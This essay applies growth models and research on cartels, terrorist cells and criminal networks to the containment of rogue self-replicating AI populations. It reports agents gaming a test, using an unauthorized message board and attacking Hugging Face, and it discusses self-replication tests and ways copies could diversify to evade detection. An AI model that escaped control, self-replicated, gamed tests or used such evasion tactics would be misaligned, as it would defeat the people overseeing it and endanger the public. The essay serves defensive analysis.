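N is the group's size, and g is its weekly growth rate when supplies are plentiful. The ceiling, K, is the largest size its supplies could support if nobody attacked it. The removal rate, r, is the share of members that opponents remove each week. Growth is proportional to N because members bring in other members. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that recruitment spreads through friends, family and neighbors, so cities with few cartel members produce few new ones.

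The group's size stops changing when growth equals removal, at N = K(1 − r/g). If r is at least as large as g, the group shrinks to zero. With growth (g) of 10 percent a week, a ceiling (K) of 10,000 and removal (r) of 6 percent a week, the group settles at 4,000.

At that point the group loses 240 members a week and replaces all of them, so the police could report 240 arrests every week for years without the group getting any smaller. Raising the removal rate to 8 percent would halve the group to 2,000, and raising it to 10 percent would eventually destroy it. Halving the ceiling would also reduce the group to 2,000, but no cut in the ceiling would destroy the group unless a shortage of supplies also slowed its growth, as it often would in practice.

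A constant removal rate is unrealistic, because a large group leaves more traces than a small one. Suppose instead that the weekly removal rate is r = 0.3N/(100 + N), where N is the number of members. Opponents then remove about 3 percent of a 10-member group and 15 percent of a 100-member group. The rate approaches a limit of 30 percent as the group grows.

The group now never reaches zero. As it shrinks, the survivors become so hard to find that growth overtakes removal again. (Bad luck could still wipe out a group of two or three, which a smooth equation leaves out.) The level at which it settles depends on how fast it grows:

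| Weekly growth rate | Size at which the group settles |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 50 |
| 20% | about 190 |
| 25% | about 400 |
| 30% | about 950 |
| 40% | about 2,760 |

Doubling the growth rate from 10 to 20 percent nearly quadruples the size at which the group settles, and going from 20 to 30 percent multiplies it by five. If the ceiling is far away, the settling size is roughly 100g/(0.3 − g), where g is the group's growth rate and 0.3 is the best removal rate its opponents can achieve. When g is well below 0.3, a somewhat faster-growing group gets only a little bigger before removal catches up, because larger groups are easier to find. As g approaches 0.3, the group has to grow enormously before that happens. Once growth exceeds 30 percent, removal never catches up, and only the ceiling stops the group.

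A government that defined containment as keeping a group below 200 members would succeed if the group grew at 20 percent and fail badly if it grew at 25 percent. It might have little warning, because the police would work just as hard in both cases and make more arrests at the higher growth rate.

Cutting the ceiling from 10,000 to 5,000 barely affects the slow-growing group, which stays at about 49. At 40 percent growth, the same cut reduces the group from 2,760 to about 1,490. Limits on supplies are therefore most useful when finding and removing members no longer works well enough.

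Prieto-Curiel and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite about removal. In their model, the state can catch only a fixed number of members in a given time, so each member becomes safer as the cartels grow. For example, if a group grows by 10 percent a week, slowing as it nears a ceiling of 10,000 members, and police can catch 50 members a week however small the group is, they will wipe out any group smaller than about 530, because it adds fewer than 50 members a week. A larger group adds members faster than police can remove them, until it settles near 9,500.

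Real police forces probably struggle to find small groups and are overwhelmed by big ones. If both assumptions hold, the same group can settle at about 50 members or at about 9,500, depending on whether it starts below or above 530. To bring it back down from 9,500, police would have to catch more than 250 members a week, five times their original capacity, because the group would have to shrink past about 5,000, the size at which it grows fastest. In this version, acting early would let police contain the group with much less effort, though it would not eradicate it.

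### From recruits to copies

For a rogue AI population, N is the number of running copies, and r is the share that defenders shut down each week. Stored weights do not count toward N, so a population at zero could still regrow from a leftover file if new copies started running faster than defenders shut them down.

A rogue AI could replace its losses by copying itself instead of recruiting, and the copies would need no persuading or training. At the recruitment rate that Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimated, Mexican cartels would take about six years to double in size even if no members died or went to prison. An AI could copy itself within hours if it had machines to run on, so its growth would depend mostly on how quickly it obtained them.

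Income and compute limit how large a population of AI copies can grow. Segerie's argument for self-sustaining growth began with an AI that earns more than its hardware costs. If each copy earns 10 percent more than it spends, and the copies reinvest the surplus every week, the population grows by 10 percent a week. As more copies compete for the same jobs or the same victims, each earns less, and growth stops when a copy earns only enough to cover its costs. A shortage of machines can stop growth sooner, or push up the price of computing until the surplus disappears.

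Rogue AI might not face some of the forces that hold cartels back. By the study's estimates, rival cartels killed more cartel members in 2021 than the state imprisoned, and without those killings the cartels would have gained almost twice as many members that year. Copies of the same AI would have less obvious reason to fight one another, although separate rogue populations might compete for the same machines.

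Removing a copy of a rogue AI, however, would cause fewer lasting problems than removing a cartel member or an insurgent. Prieto-Curiel told Zissis that imprisoned cartel members continue to run extortion by phone, and that many return to the cartels when they are released, after about eight years on average. A deleted copy does nothing further. Heavy-handed force also tends to help insurgents, because soldiers who attack the wrong village give its people a reason to fight. A cloud company that closes the wrong customer's account loses money and goodwill, but it does not create new copies of the AI.

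The objection from Caulkins and colleagues also applies to rogue AI. An AI that can recognize a failing strategy will not keep growing in the same way after defenders block it, so its growth rate before a crackdown may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can copy themselves, which is the part of the growth rate that a laboratory can measure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on models available up to mid-2025. They rated autonomous replication "speculative," the weakest grade on their scale, because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. The review also doesn't cover the later models that produced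 the most striking results.

High success rates can reflect easy tasks. *SOCK* (2025), a set of standard tests, covered eight models and reported success in 65 percent of model-task pairings. But it counts copying a file within one machine as a form of self-replication, alongside the much harder task of copying to another machine.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which an AI agent had to break into a second computer and leave a working AI model running there, without human help. In the table, the Claude models are from Anthropic, the GPT models are from OpenAI, and the Qwen models have weights that anyone can download.

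| Model | Release | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 33% | 27% |

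The first column of percentages measures ability better, and Air and colleagues emphasize it. The second is closer to what would happen if someone simply gave the model the instruction. The two columns differ widely for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time.

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. They showed skill at installing an AI on another machine but did not reproduce themselves. The Qwen models did reproduce themselves, and in one run a Qwen model copied itself across three further machines in under three hours, with each copy launching the next.

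The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one known type of weakness and no added defenses, and nobody tried to find or remove the copies. The researchers also told the agents to replicate, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an AI would do so unprompted.

A population of AI copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. The success rate determines how many attempts that takes, which is about 17 at Opus 4's 6 percent and one or two at Opus 4.6's 81 percent. This improvement would matter a great deal if it carried over to defended machines, where each failed attempt might also alert someone, but no test has yet measured whether it does.

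In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which concluded that much smaller models might be only months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected household devices. Small models could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match that performance by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

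According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the simplified tests left out some security steps. Critics cited by The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) added that the experiments did not show self-replication at all, because the model controlling them ran elsewhere. That seems a fair objection to any claim that household devices can already host a self-sustaining population, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that models are quickly gaining the necessary skills.

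Zhou and Freeman thought such a population might double over a period of days, which is slow for malicious software but extremely fast compared with a cartel. If the copies doubled every week, defenders would have to eliminate half of them each week to hold the number steady. If the copies doubled every three days, defenders would have to eliminate about four-fifths each week. The illustration's 30 percent limit would be far too low, and containment would depend on the ceiling unless defenders could remove software much faster than police remove people.

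### Whether the supply of processors can be closed

The 2024 exchange between Ngo, Greenblatt and Wijk was largely about the ceiling on the number of rogue copies. In terms of the growth model, Ngo and Wijk disagree less than they seem to. Wijk conceded that the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply. This implies a low ceiling, which is most of what Ngo needed to argue that rogue AIs would stay marginal. Ngo and Wijk still disagree about whether the number of copies could reach zero. A low ceiling would not bring it to zero unless the chip shortage also slowed growth below the removal rate, or left too few chips in any one place to run a copy.

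Ngo also argued that rogue AIs with little compute could keep up with AI companies only if the companies slowed down, and that governments able to organize a slowdown could cut off the rogue AIs' compute too. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the danger but thought that cutting off rogue AIs completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies, which are easier to track because they have human employees.

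Both sides were mostly discussing large models on data-center chips. Few firms make those chips, and the chips are expensive enough that sellers can reasonably check who is buying. Controls on new data-center chips would not affect household devices, which are already in people's homes. Zhou and Freeman stress that a population spread across such devices would have no central point to shut off. In their tests, a small model ran on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

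A model that fits on a cheap device is much weaker than one that needs a rack of servers. It would probably earn less and find it harder to avoid detection, and thousands of copies might have less total computing power than a single rack. So the ceiling on the number of copies could be high for small models and low for large ones. If so, chip controls might do little to reduce the number of rogue copies but still keep the most capable models scarce among them.

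## Removing leaders and breaking networks apart

The growth model treats all members of a group as interchangeable, so in the model the police gain as much by arresting a lookout as by arresting the boss. Governments plainly think some members matter more than others, since they spend years hunting one person, and police analysts map criminal networks to work out whose arrest would do the most damage. If a few people hold a group together, a state could destroy the group by removing them, even if it never catches members as fast as the group recruits them.

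### What a group loses with its leader

The Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement in Sri Lanka, launched uprisings in 1971 and 1987, and both collapsed soon after the government captured the movement's leader, Rohana Wijeweera. He had planned the operations himself, and his subordinates failed to carry them out once he was gone, according to Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). Other leaders matter because their followers obey nobody else, or because only the leader knows the foreign sponsor or the arms dealer.

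Price argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) that removing a leader works only if the leader is important to the group and hard to replace. He thinks terrorist leaders usually meet both conditions. They write little down for fear of the police, and train few deputies for fear of a coup. Abimael Guzmán, who led Peru's Shining Path, prepared no one to command in his absence. The Palestinian militant Abu Nidal ordered the murder of 170 followers in a single night because he suspected them of treason. A group motivated by belief also needs someone who can inspire it. The leaders who succeeded Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction after German police jailed him may have been better managers, but they never had the same control.

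Drug cartels are just as violent and secretive, but they pay their members, and the money keeps attracting new bosses despite the danger. Price cites a leaked 2010 US customs report, which concluded that removing key cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. But the trade also outlived the Medellín cartel, so its survival is weak evidence of how losing leaders affects the cartels themselves.

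Removing a leader can also provoke revenge. After the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, retaliatory bombings of four buses killed more than fifty people. The group may also split into factions that fight each other. In July 2024, US authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa Cartel. By September his followers were at war with a faction led by the sons of Joaquín Guzmán, and killings in Sinaloa rose sharply. One of those sons had apparently delivered Zambada to the Americans, so both the betrayal and the loss of a leader helped start the war. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that weakening a cartel can put the people living near it in more danger.

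### Why the main studies disagree

In *When Heads Roll*, a 2009 study, the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting from 1945 onward and counted a removal as successful if the group collapsed within two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of the groups that never lost a leader collapsed, and that groups that did lose one collapsed less often. On those figures, killing or arresting leaders appears counterproductive.

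A simple comparison like this one is biased because groups that last longer have more time to lose a leader. A group that falls apart in its first year will usually be counted among those that kept their leader. Even if removing leaders had no effect, the groups that lost them would tend to be the more durable ones.

Price avoided this problem by using survival analysis, a method doctors use to compare treatments. For each year, he estimated the chance that an active group would end, and he counted a group as having lost its leader only from the date of the loss. His data cover 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008, nearly all of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end in a given year as groups that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

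The effect was strongest in young groups. In Price's preferred model, losing a leader multiplies a group's yearly risk of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years. The multiplier is nearly nine for a new group and about four for a ten-year-old one. Price writes that the effect may vanish at about twenty years, but in his formula the risk still doubles at that age and the effect doesn't reach zero until about thirty. Presumably he means that by twenty years the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

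His raw counts also point the opposite way from Jordan's. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 93 had ended by 2008, or 71 percent, compared with 44 of the other 76, or 58 percent. Among groups with fewer than 100 members that lost a leader, 36 out of 37 had ended. (Price's statistical models nevertheless found no reliable difference between small and large groups.)

Jordan replied in *Article Review 15* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years. She argued that if a group declines ten years after its leader's death, something else may well have caused the decline. She also doubted that terrorist groups depend on charismatic leaders as much as Price supposed. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept bureaucratic records despite the risk to its security, and an organization with rules and files can replace a leader more easily.

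| Study | Cases | Compared with | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 study | 298 incidents since 1945 | Groups that did not lose a leader | Collapse within two years | Groups that lost leaders failed less often |
| Price | 204 removals, 207 terrorist groups | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | Risk of ending in each year | Risk 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
| Johnston | 118 attempts, 90 insurgencies | Failed attempts | End of the war in the same year | 27 percentage points more likely |

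### Learning from near misses

Survival analysis cannot rule out that a government that captured the enemy's leader would have won anyway. A government that is already winning has more informers and controls more territory, so it is more likely to catch the leader, and it is also more likely to win the war soon afterwards.

Nobody can run an experiment that chooses at random which leaders to remove, so Johnston compared successful attempts to remove leaders with attempts that failed by luck. In 1916, agents working for the US general John Pershing poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. In the 1990s, Russian agents reportedly hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he rode in another. Both governments had decided to strike and had come close. If only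 chance separates such failures from the successes, any difference in what happened next is probably an effect of the leader's removal.

Of the 118 attempts to remove a leader that Johnston found, 46 succeeded. The war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. Failed attempts made little difference compared with years that had no attempt, so botched raids that angered the population don't explain the gap. Even so, the war continued past the end of the year after roughly two-thirds of the successful attempts.

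The results on violence are less certain. When Johnston controlled for region and type of attack, successful removals were associated with fewer deaths and fewer insurgent attacks. Without those controls, neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for attacks was for a slight increase.

Johnston's method works only if luck decides which attempts succeed. He checked this by comparing successful and failed attempts on six characteristics, including the country's income, the size of its army and the height of the terrain. Only population differed noticeably. But none of the six measures who was winning at the time. About a third of the attempts took place during combat operations, when a winning army is much more likely to reach the enemy's headquarters. One of the successes was the killing of Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, by Sri Lankan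 soldiers in 2009. They had already overrun almost all of his territory, so his death was more a result of the victory than a cause of it. Adjusting for the type of attempt hardly changed Johnston's estimates, but that adjustment cannot separate a lucky ambush from a final assault. Some of the 32 points probably reflect wars that governments were about to win.

Jordan objected to the comparison for a different reason. A group whose leader survives one attempt may have lost other leaders before, so judging a whole policy of hunting leaders would require a comparison with groups whose leaders nobody targeted. Some groups did lose several leaders. Johnston's list of successful removals includes Algeria's Armed Islamic Group five times between 1992 and 2002.

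The three studies differ mainly in what they compare the outcomes with. In all of them, a group that loses its leader usually survives for some time. The better comparisons, those of Price and Johnston, suggest that the loss still makes an early end more likely. The two conflict on how a group's age changes this effect. Johnston found a larger effect in insurgencies that had lasted more than ten years, but he had only 27 observations of them. Organization probably matters as much as age. Jordan's later book traces how the leadership of Hamas survived 81 targeting incidents. According to the review from NDU Press (2023), she attributes this to a well-structured bureaucracy, social services and community support.

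### When police cut a network

Arresting someone who connects separate groups may be more useful than arresting the boss. If one money launderer serves two smuggling crews that otherwise have no contact, his arrest separates them. Network researchers measure this position by "betweenness", which is how often a person lies on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) compared five ways of choosing whom to remove from simulated criminal networks. Removing the people with the highest betweenness broke up the networks in the fewest steps.

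Police arrests can do much less damage to a network than removing its most important members would. da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, studied a child abuse forum that Brazil's federal police raided between 2014 and 2016. Only 7.4 percent of the users shared relevant content. To disconnect this core completely, the police would have had to remove about 60 percent of it, and their arrests did about as much damage to the network as removing people at random. The police could arrest only the people they could identify, and removing others might have done more damage.

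Criminals can make new contacts, but these calculations mostly treat the network as fixed. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents a model that includes new contacts, using Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023. The records describe who dealt with whom and what each person did, such as trading, driving, guarding or financing. Drug trafficking dominated, and people mostly worked with others in different roles.

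Each simulated person in the model repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to work with. A partner with different skills brings a larger gain, but each extra tie raises the risk of detection. The researchers adjusted the model until its networks resembled the Dutch one. Halfway through each run they intervened, for instance by arresting some people, which cut all ties to those arrested. The others could then form new ties, but only with their contacts' contacts.

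Arresting the people with the highest betweenness reduced crime more than other arrests did, but the effect soon faded. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people according to their role lowered crime in some runs and raised it in others. Sometimes the network ended up with fewer ties and more crime, a result termed "criminal opacity amplification". A sparse network coordinates less efficiently, but it is also harder for the police to observe.

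The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) concludes that police should keep adjusting their interventions as a network changes, instead of relying on single large operations. The evidence for this sensible-sounding advice is weaker than the announcement implies. The network's structure came from police records, but the arrests and the recovery were simulated. The settings that best matched the Dutch data also made the simulated criminals err often in their decisions. The researchers say the model has only one resting state when the error rate is high, so a network would tend to return to that state after almost any disturbance. Part of the recovery may therefore come from the model rather than from the criminals' behavior.

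The study's real-world example is Operation Venetic, in which French, British and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Dutch authorities reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam months later, and British drug markets soon rebounded. This shows the trade recovered, but not whether the same networks recovered or new ones replaced them.

In other simulations, too, a limited attack on key members can work poorly. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, modeled an online drug market with 7,295 users. Removing its most important members worked well only on a large scale. When the police could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more sales by removing many marginal users or by flooding the market with misleading signals. Diviák (2024), in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*,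 warns that a street gang may be more cohesive after it recovers than it was before the disruption.

### Copies without a leader

By Price's two conditions, removing a leader should do little harm to a population of identical AI copies, because every copy would have the same skills and could take over another's work almost at once. Splitting the population would not deprive it of much skill either. A smuggling network suffers when the police isolate its only chemist, but an isolated copy can still do everything the others can.

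Some things are harder to duplicate than skill. One copy might control the population's money, have the trust of a human helper who accepts deliveries, or occupy the only machines powerful enough for retraining. The AI could protect itself by giving every copy the password to the money, but then defenders who seized one copy could empty the account. Criminals face much the same choice between efficiency and security when they add contacts. If a large model is spread over 20 servers, as in Wijk's example, shutting down one server would also stop the model until a spare took over.

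Identical copies would also have a weakness that no human group has. Defenders who captured one copy could run it on their own machines, put it in the same situation thousands of times, and look for a habit that gives it away or an input that makes it reveal where it is running. What they learned would probably apply to the other copies, as long as those had similar instructions and memories. With a human network, a method of questioning that works on one smuggler may not work on his partners. This argument is based on how AI models work, since there is no record of a large rogue population to check it against.

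A shared weakness affects the chance of removing every copy more than it affects the average number removed. Suppose there are 1,000 copies on machines that defenders can inspect, and a test has a 90 percent chance of recognizing any given copy. If the copies all differ in ways that matter to the test, about 100 will escape, and the chance of catching all 1,000 is practically zero. If the copies are identical, the test has a 90 percent chance of catching all of them and a 10 percent chance of catching none. The expected number of survivors is 100 in both cases.

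In-between cases depend on how many variants there are. The figures below assume that copies of the same variant share all their weaknesses and that different variants share none.

| Number of variants | Chance that the test catches every copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

These figures probably exaggerate how much variety helps the AI, because real variants would overlap, and inputs that fool one model often fool others. But the example also assumes that defenders can access every machine, and getting that access may be the hardest part. A test that recognizes a running copy can't detect weights stored on a disconnected drive.

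A rogue AI could make its copies differ in several ways, some of them very easy. Changing a single number in the weights would defeat a search for the exact file but barely change the AI's behavior, so defenders would do better to look for flaws in behavior. Separate retraining could remove some of those flaws, but it takes computing power and skill, and a botched attempt could leave a copy less capable. The AI could also install an entirely different model, as the Claude and GPT agents did in the tests by Air and colleagues.

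Defenders might speed up the divergence by accident. If one copy in 1,000 differs in a way that the test misses, removing the other 999 leaves only the copy that the test can't detect, much as an antibiotic can leave behind resistant bacteria. If that copy's population doubled every week, it would number about 1,000 after ten weeks. Using the test on a few copies at a time would also give the rest a chance to notice and change, so defenders would gain the most from a newly discovered flaw by using it against as many copies as possible at once.

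Variety would cause problems for the AI too. Copies that retrained separately might develop different goals, fail to recognize one another or compete for the same machines. A rogue AI population that diversified to escape a common weakness might create the kind of rivalry in which Mexico's cartels lose so many members.

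## Hiding, acting together and safe havens

Wijk's idea of dividing a rogue AI population into separate cells is one that human groups have used for more than a century. When the members of different cells know little about each other, police find it hard to get from one cell to the next, but the members also find it hard to work together. Working together requires messages, meetings and records, all of which the police can discover.

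### Why covert groups keep records

In the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander wrote an angry note to one of its explosives experts. The expert had taken 75,000 rupees for his family's plane tickets, booked seats costing 40,000 and kept the rest. Shapiro and Siegel quote the note in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (2012), where they try to explain why people in hiding would put such things on paper.

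Leaders of covert groups must rely on people who may steal, shirk or attack the wrong target. To keep control, leaders have to watch these people closely, but doing so creates evidence for the police. In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Shapiro treats this as a problem that no terrorist group can escape. As Marone (2014) explains in a review of the book, secrecy loses a group money and weakens its control over whom its members attack. The size of these losses depends on how far the members' aims differ from the leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks would help the cause, and how much pressure the government is applying.

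A rough calculation shows why contact between members is so dangerous. Suppose each member can identify k others whom the police have not yet found, and each identification leads to an arrest with probability q. Each arrest then leads to kq more on average, so the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − kq) as long as kq is below 1. If q is 20 percent, the group loses an average of about 1.7 people per initial arrest when each member can identify two others, and five people when each can identify four. If each can identify more than five, a single arrest can lead to the arrest of much of the group.

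Contact is useful for more than passing on orders. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a criminal organization in which sharing information among members helps them cooperate but leaves them more exposed to the police. The best compromise may be a set of cells or a hierarchy, depending on how the police search.

Records help a leader tell dishonesty from bad luck. In an invented example, an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time if the organizer spends all the money he is given for it, and 40 percent of the time if he steals some. If the leader initially thinks theft and honesty are equally likely, one failure raises the probability of theft to 75 percent, so he would still have a one in four chance of punishing an honest man. Six failures in ten attacks raise it to about 98 percent. But someone has to keep track of all ten results, and the leader may die before the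 last attack.

A large company could dismiss anyone who failed, but a terrorist group has few replacements, and a dismissed member might reveal its secrets. Shapiro and Siegel analyzed a leader with only two organizers to choose from and found that he may sometimes do best to use the worse one. The better organizer loses work for a while after a failure, which gives him a reason to try harder. This works only if both of them know the history.

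To find out how common such paperwork is, Shapiro and Siegel read 90 memoirs by members of 32 terrorist groups active since 1880. Of these, 57 described serious conflicts of interest inside the group, 65 described at least three levels of authority, and 25 mentioned records or other monitoring that made the group less secure. The true share for record-keeping and monitoring is probably higher, because few memoirists would dwell on something as dull as bookkeeping.

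### The Sinjar papers

In October 2007, coalition forces raided a site near Sinjar, Iraq, close to the Syrian border, and captured files from a branch of the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shapiro and Siegel studied 109 of the documents. They included 44 pledges signed by fighters, 43 reports on personnel, equipment and money, and 10 receipts, as well as blank forms for tracking weapons, receiving funds and swearing allegiance.

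The branch required two signatures for every payment, one when a member received the money and another to show how he had spent it. Its registers of foreign volunteers listed each man's name and arrival date, what he had brought, and whether he had come to fight or to die in a suicide attack. When someone left, the register recorded his reason and who had approved his departure.

The leaders understood the danger. One memo told local commanders to send their information to the branch's administrator every week on a flash drive and to keep none of it themselves. This protected the local cells, but anyone who raided the administrator would find nearly everything.

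They accepted the risk because their own men were losing them support. The volunteers came from many countries and were eager for violence, and some robbed the people they lived among. As early as December 2004, al-Qaeda in Iraq published a list of members who had taken part in mugging and looting, and disowned them. By the summer of 2006 its relations with people in western Iraq were worsening, and careful financial records helped it claim to be honest with their money.

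The paperwork grew more detailed over time. A financial report for late October to late December 2006 grouped spending under broad headings such as guest houses and salaries. By February 2007, the branch's reports covered two weeks each and listed every payment with its recipient and purpose. In May, a media office asked local sections for signed applications from all their soldiers and offered to help any section that could not make photocopies.

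Shapiro and Siegel warn that these papers are not a random sample, and the officials who lost them may have kept more records than most. Capturing the papers did not destroy the organization. If Jordan is right that such files make leaders easier to replace, the files may even have helped it survive.

### Cells that lose touch

A group that avoids records and central control has other problems. In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argue that international relations scholars have exaggerated the strength of loose criminal and terrorist networks, partly because successful networks are easier to notice than failed ones.

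One case is the Quebec Liberation Front, a scattered group of militants who wanted an independent Quebec. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, apparently unaware of the plan, kidnapped the province's labor minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the group would release both hostages if the government met two of its demands, while the second insisted on all of them. Laporte was killed, and the movement lost its popular support. The cells had not been feuding beforehand, but they had no reliable way to agree on anything.

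Secrecy also makes it harder for cells to learn from one another's mistakes. In Montreal, police watched a drug-importing network for two years and seized its shipments, but let it keep operating while they gathered evidence. The traffickers blamed one another and took bigger risks to make up for their losses. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, found that the network became less centralized under this pressure, and they suggest that its flexibility, usually considered a strength, may have contributed to its collapse.

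Al-Qaeda provides evidence on both sides. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones point out that its leaders closely supervised the 1998 embassy bombings and the September 11 attacks, and that many of the later, looser cells were careless. But Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that plots tied to the senior leadership succeeded only half the time, less often than plots by sympathizers with no direct connection to the leadership. The two findings may be compatible, because leaders who attempt much harder plots, such as hijacking four airliners rather than leaving a bomb on a train, can fail more often and still do more damage.

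The Provisional IRA does not fit easily with the idea that a group must give up control to gain secrecy. Between 1976 and 1979 it moved its military operations into cells, trained members to resist interrogation and set up an internal security squad. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and says such innovations are rare. Marone reasonably asks what counts as new technology, and whether the trade-off is less rigid than Shapiro claims. These questions matter for AI because a population of agents that can copy themselves and exchange encrypted messages would have organizational technology that no human group has had.

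*Dynamic patterns of terrorist networks*, a study of eleven Islamic extremist networks, found that they became better connected as they prepared to attack, with the most connected members gaining even more ties. It suggests that groups hide best when they are least active, and that police have the most to find just before an attack.

### Informants, defectors and neighbors

Police depend heavily on informants. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 had no secure link to al-Qaeda, so it looked for recruits and weapons locally. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones, this put it in contact with a Moroccan informant posing as an imam and several drug informants, who almost stopped the attack. Ramzi Yousef, a conspirator in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, tried to recruit a student he barely knew, who then gave information that led to Yousef's arrest.

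To lower this risk, covert groups mostly recruit people they already know. In one sample of Italy's Red Brigades, 70 percent of recruits had a friend in the organization, and at least 75 percent of a sample of jihadist fighters had earlier family or friendship ties. Relying on such ties limits how fast a group can grow. Italian groups that let local leaders recruit without background checks grew more easily, but the state infiltrated them thoroughly, and many of them centralized again.

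Living together also builds loyalty. West Germany's left-wing terrorists in the 1970s met face to face at universities and rarely betrayed each other under interrogation. The country's right-wing groups were scattered, their members often left, and those arrested frequently informed on the rest.

Jones and Libicki attributed much of the success of policing to local knowledge. Police who have worked in a town for years know things that an army on a six-month tour does not, such as who has stopped going to work and whose cousin has come into money.

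### Foreign refuges and sponsors

Local police can do little about a group whose leaders live across a border. Until 2001, al-Qaeda could train recruits and plan attacks in Afghanistan because the Taliban government allowed it to. When it lost that base, it lost much of its ability to approve and supervise operations. In the growth model, a refuge has a similar effect to the assumption that small groups are hard to find, because both leave survivors who can rebuild the group.

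A refuge is safe only while the host government is willing to leave it alone. The Basque separatist group ETA long used southwestern France as a base. In November 1986, French police seized a large cache of ETA's papers at a chair factory, and French and Spanish police used the papers in a series of damaging raids. The next year, French police caught one of ETA's top leaders carrying a chart of the group's structure.

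Foreign sponsors can be just as unreliable. The gap Connable and Libicki found between insurgents with a state sponsor and those whose sponsor had withdrawn suggests how much losing a sponsor can hurt a group. But part of that gap may exist because governments choose to back insurgents who are already strong. Sponsors also have their own aims. Egypt, Syria and the Gulf monarchies funded rival factions of the Palestine Liberation Organization, which made its infighting worse.

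### Trust among copies

Copies of one AI could do without much of this. Terrorist leaders audit their organizers because the organizers may have different aims. Copies with the same weights and similar instructions would probably have much the same aims, so by Shapiro's reasoning they would need less monitoring and could act together at less risk. They also would not need relatives to vouch for them or villagers to feed them, and police could not threaten them with prison.

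Copies of a rogue AI would still have to recognize one another. Brothers know each other by sight, but a program cannot see who sent it a message. The sender can prove that it holds a secret key, but defenders who capture a copy may also get its key. They could then use the copy as an informant, and it would not show the nervousness that can expose a human informant.

An AI agent's memory tends to be a set of text files, so defenders who seize the machine may get the agent's notes along with the agent itself. Encryption can protect the notes while the machine is switched off, but a running copy of the agent has to be able to read them, so defenders who seize a running machine may be able to read them too.

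The best evidence on whether AI agents can organize themselves comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents running separately used an unauthorized message board from July 7 to 13. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days on related technical problems.

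Greenblatt investigated the incident with Wijk, his partner in the 2024 debate, and Ajeya Cotra over a total of six days at OpenAI. Their full report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and about 700 agents that joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their work.

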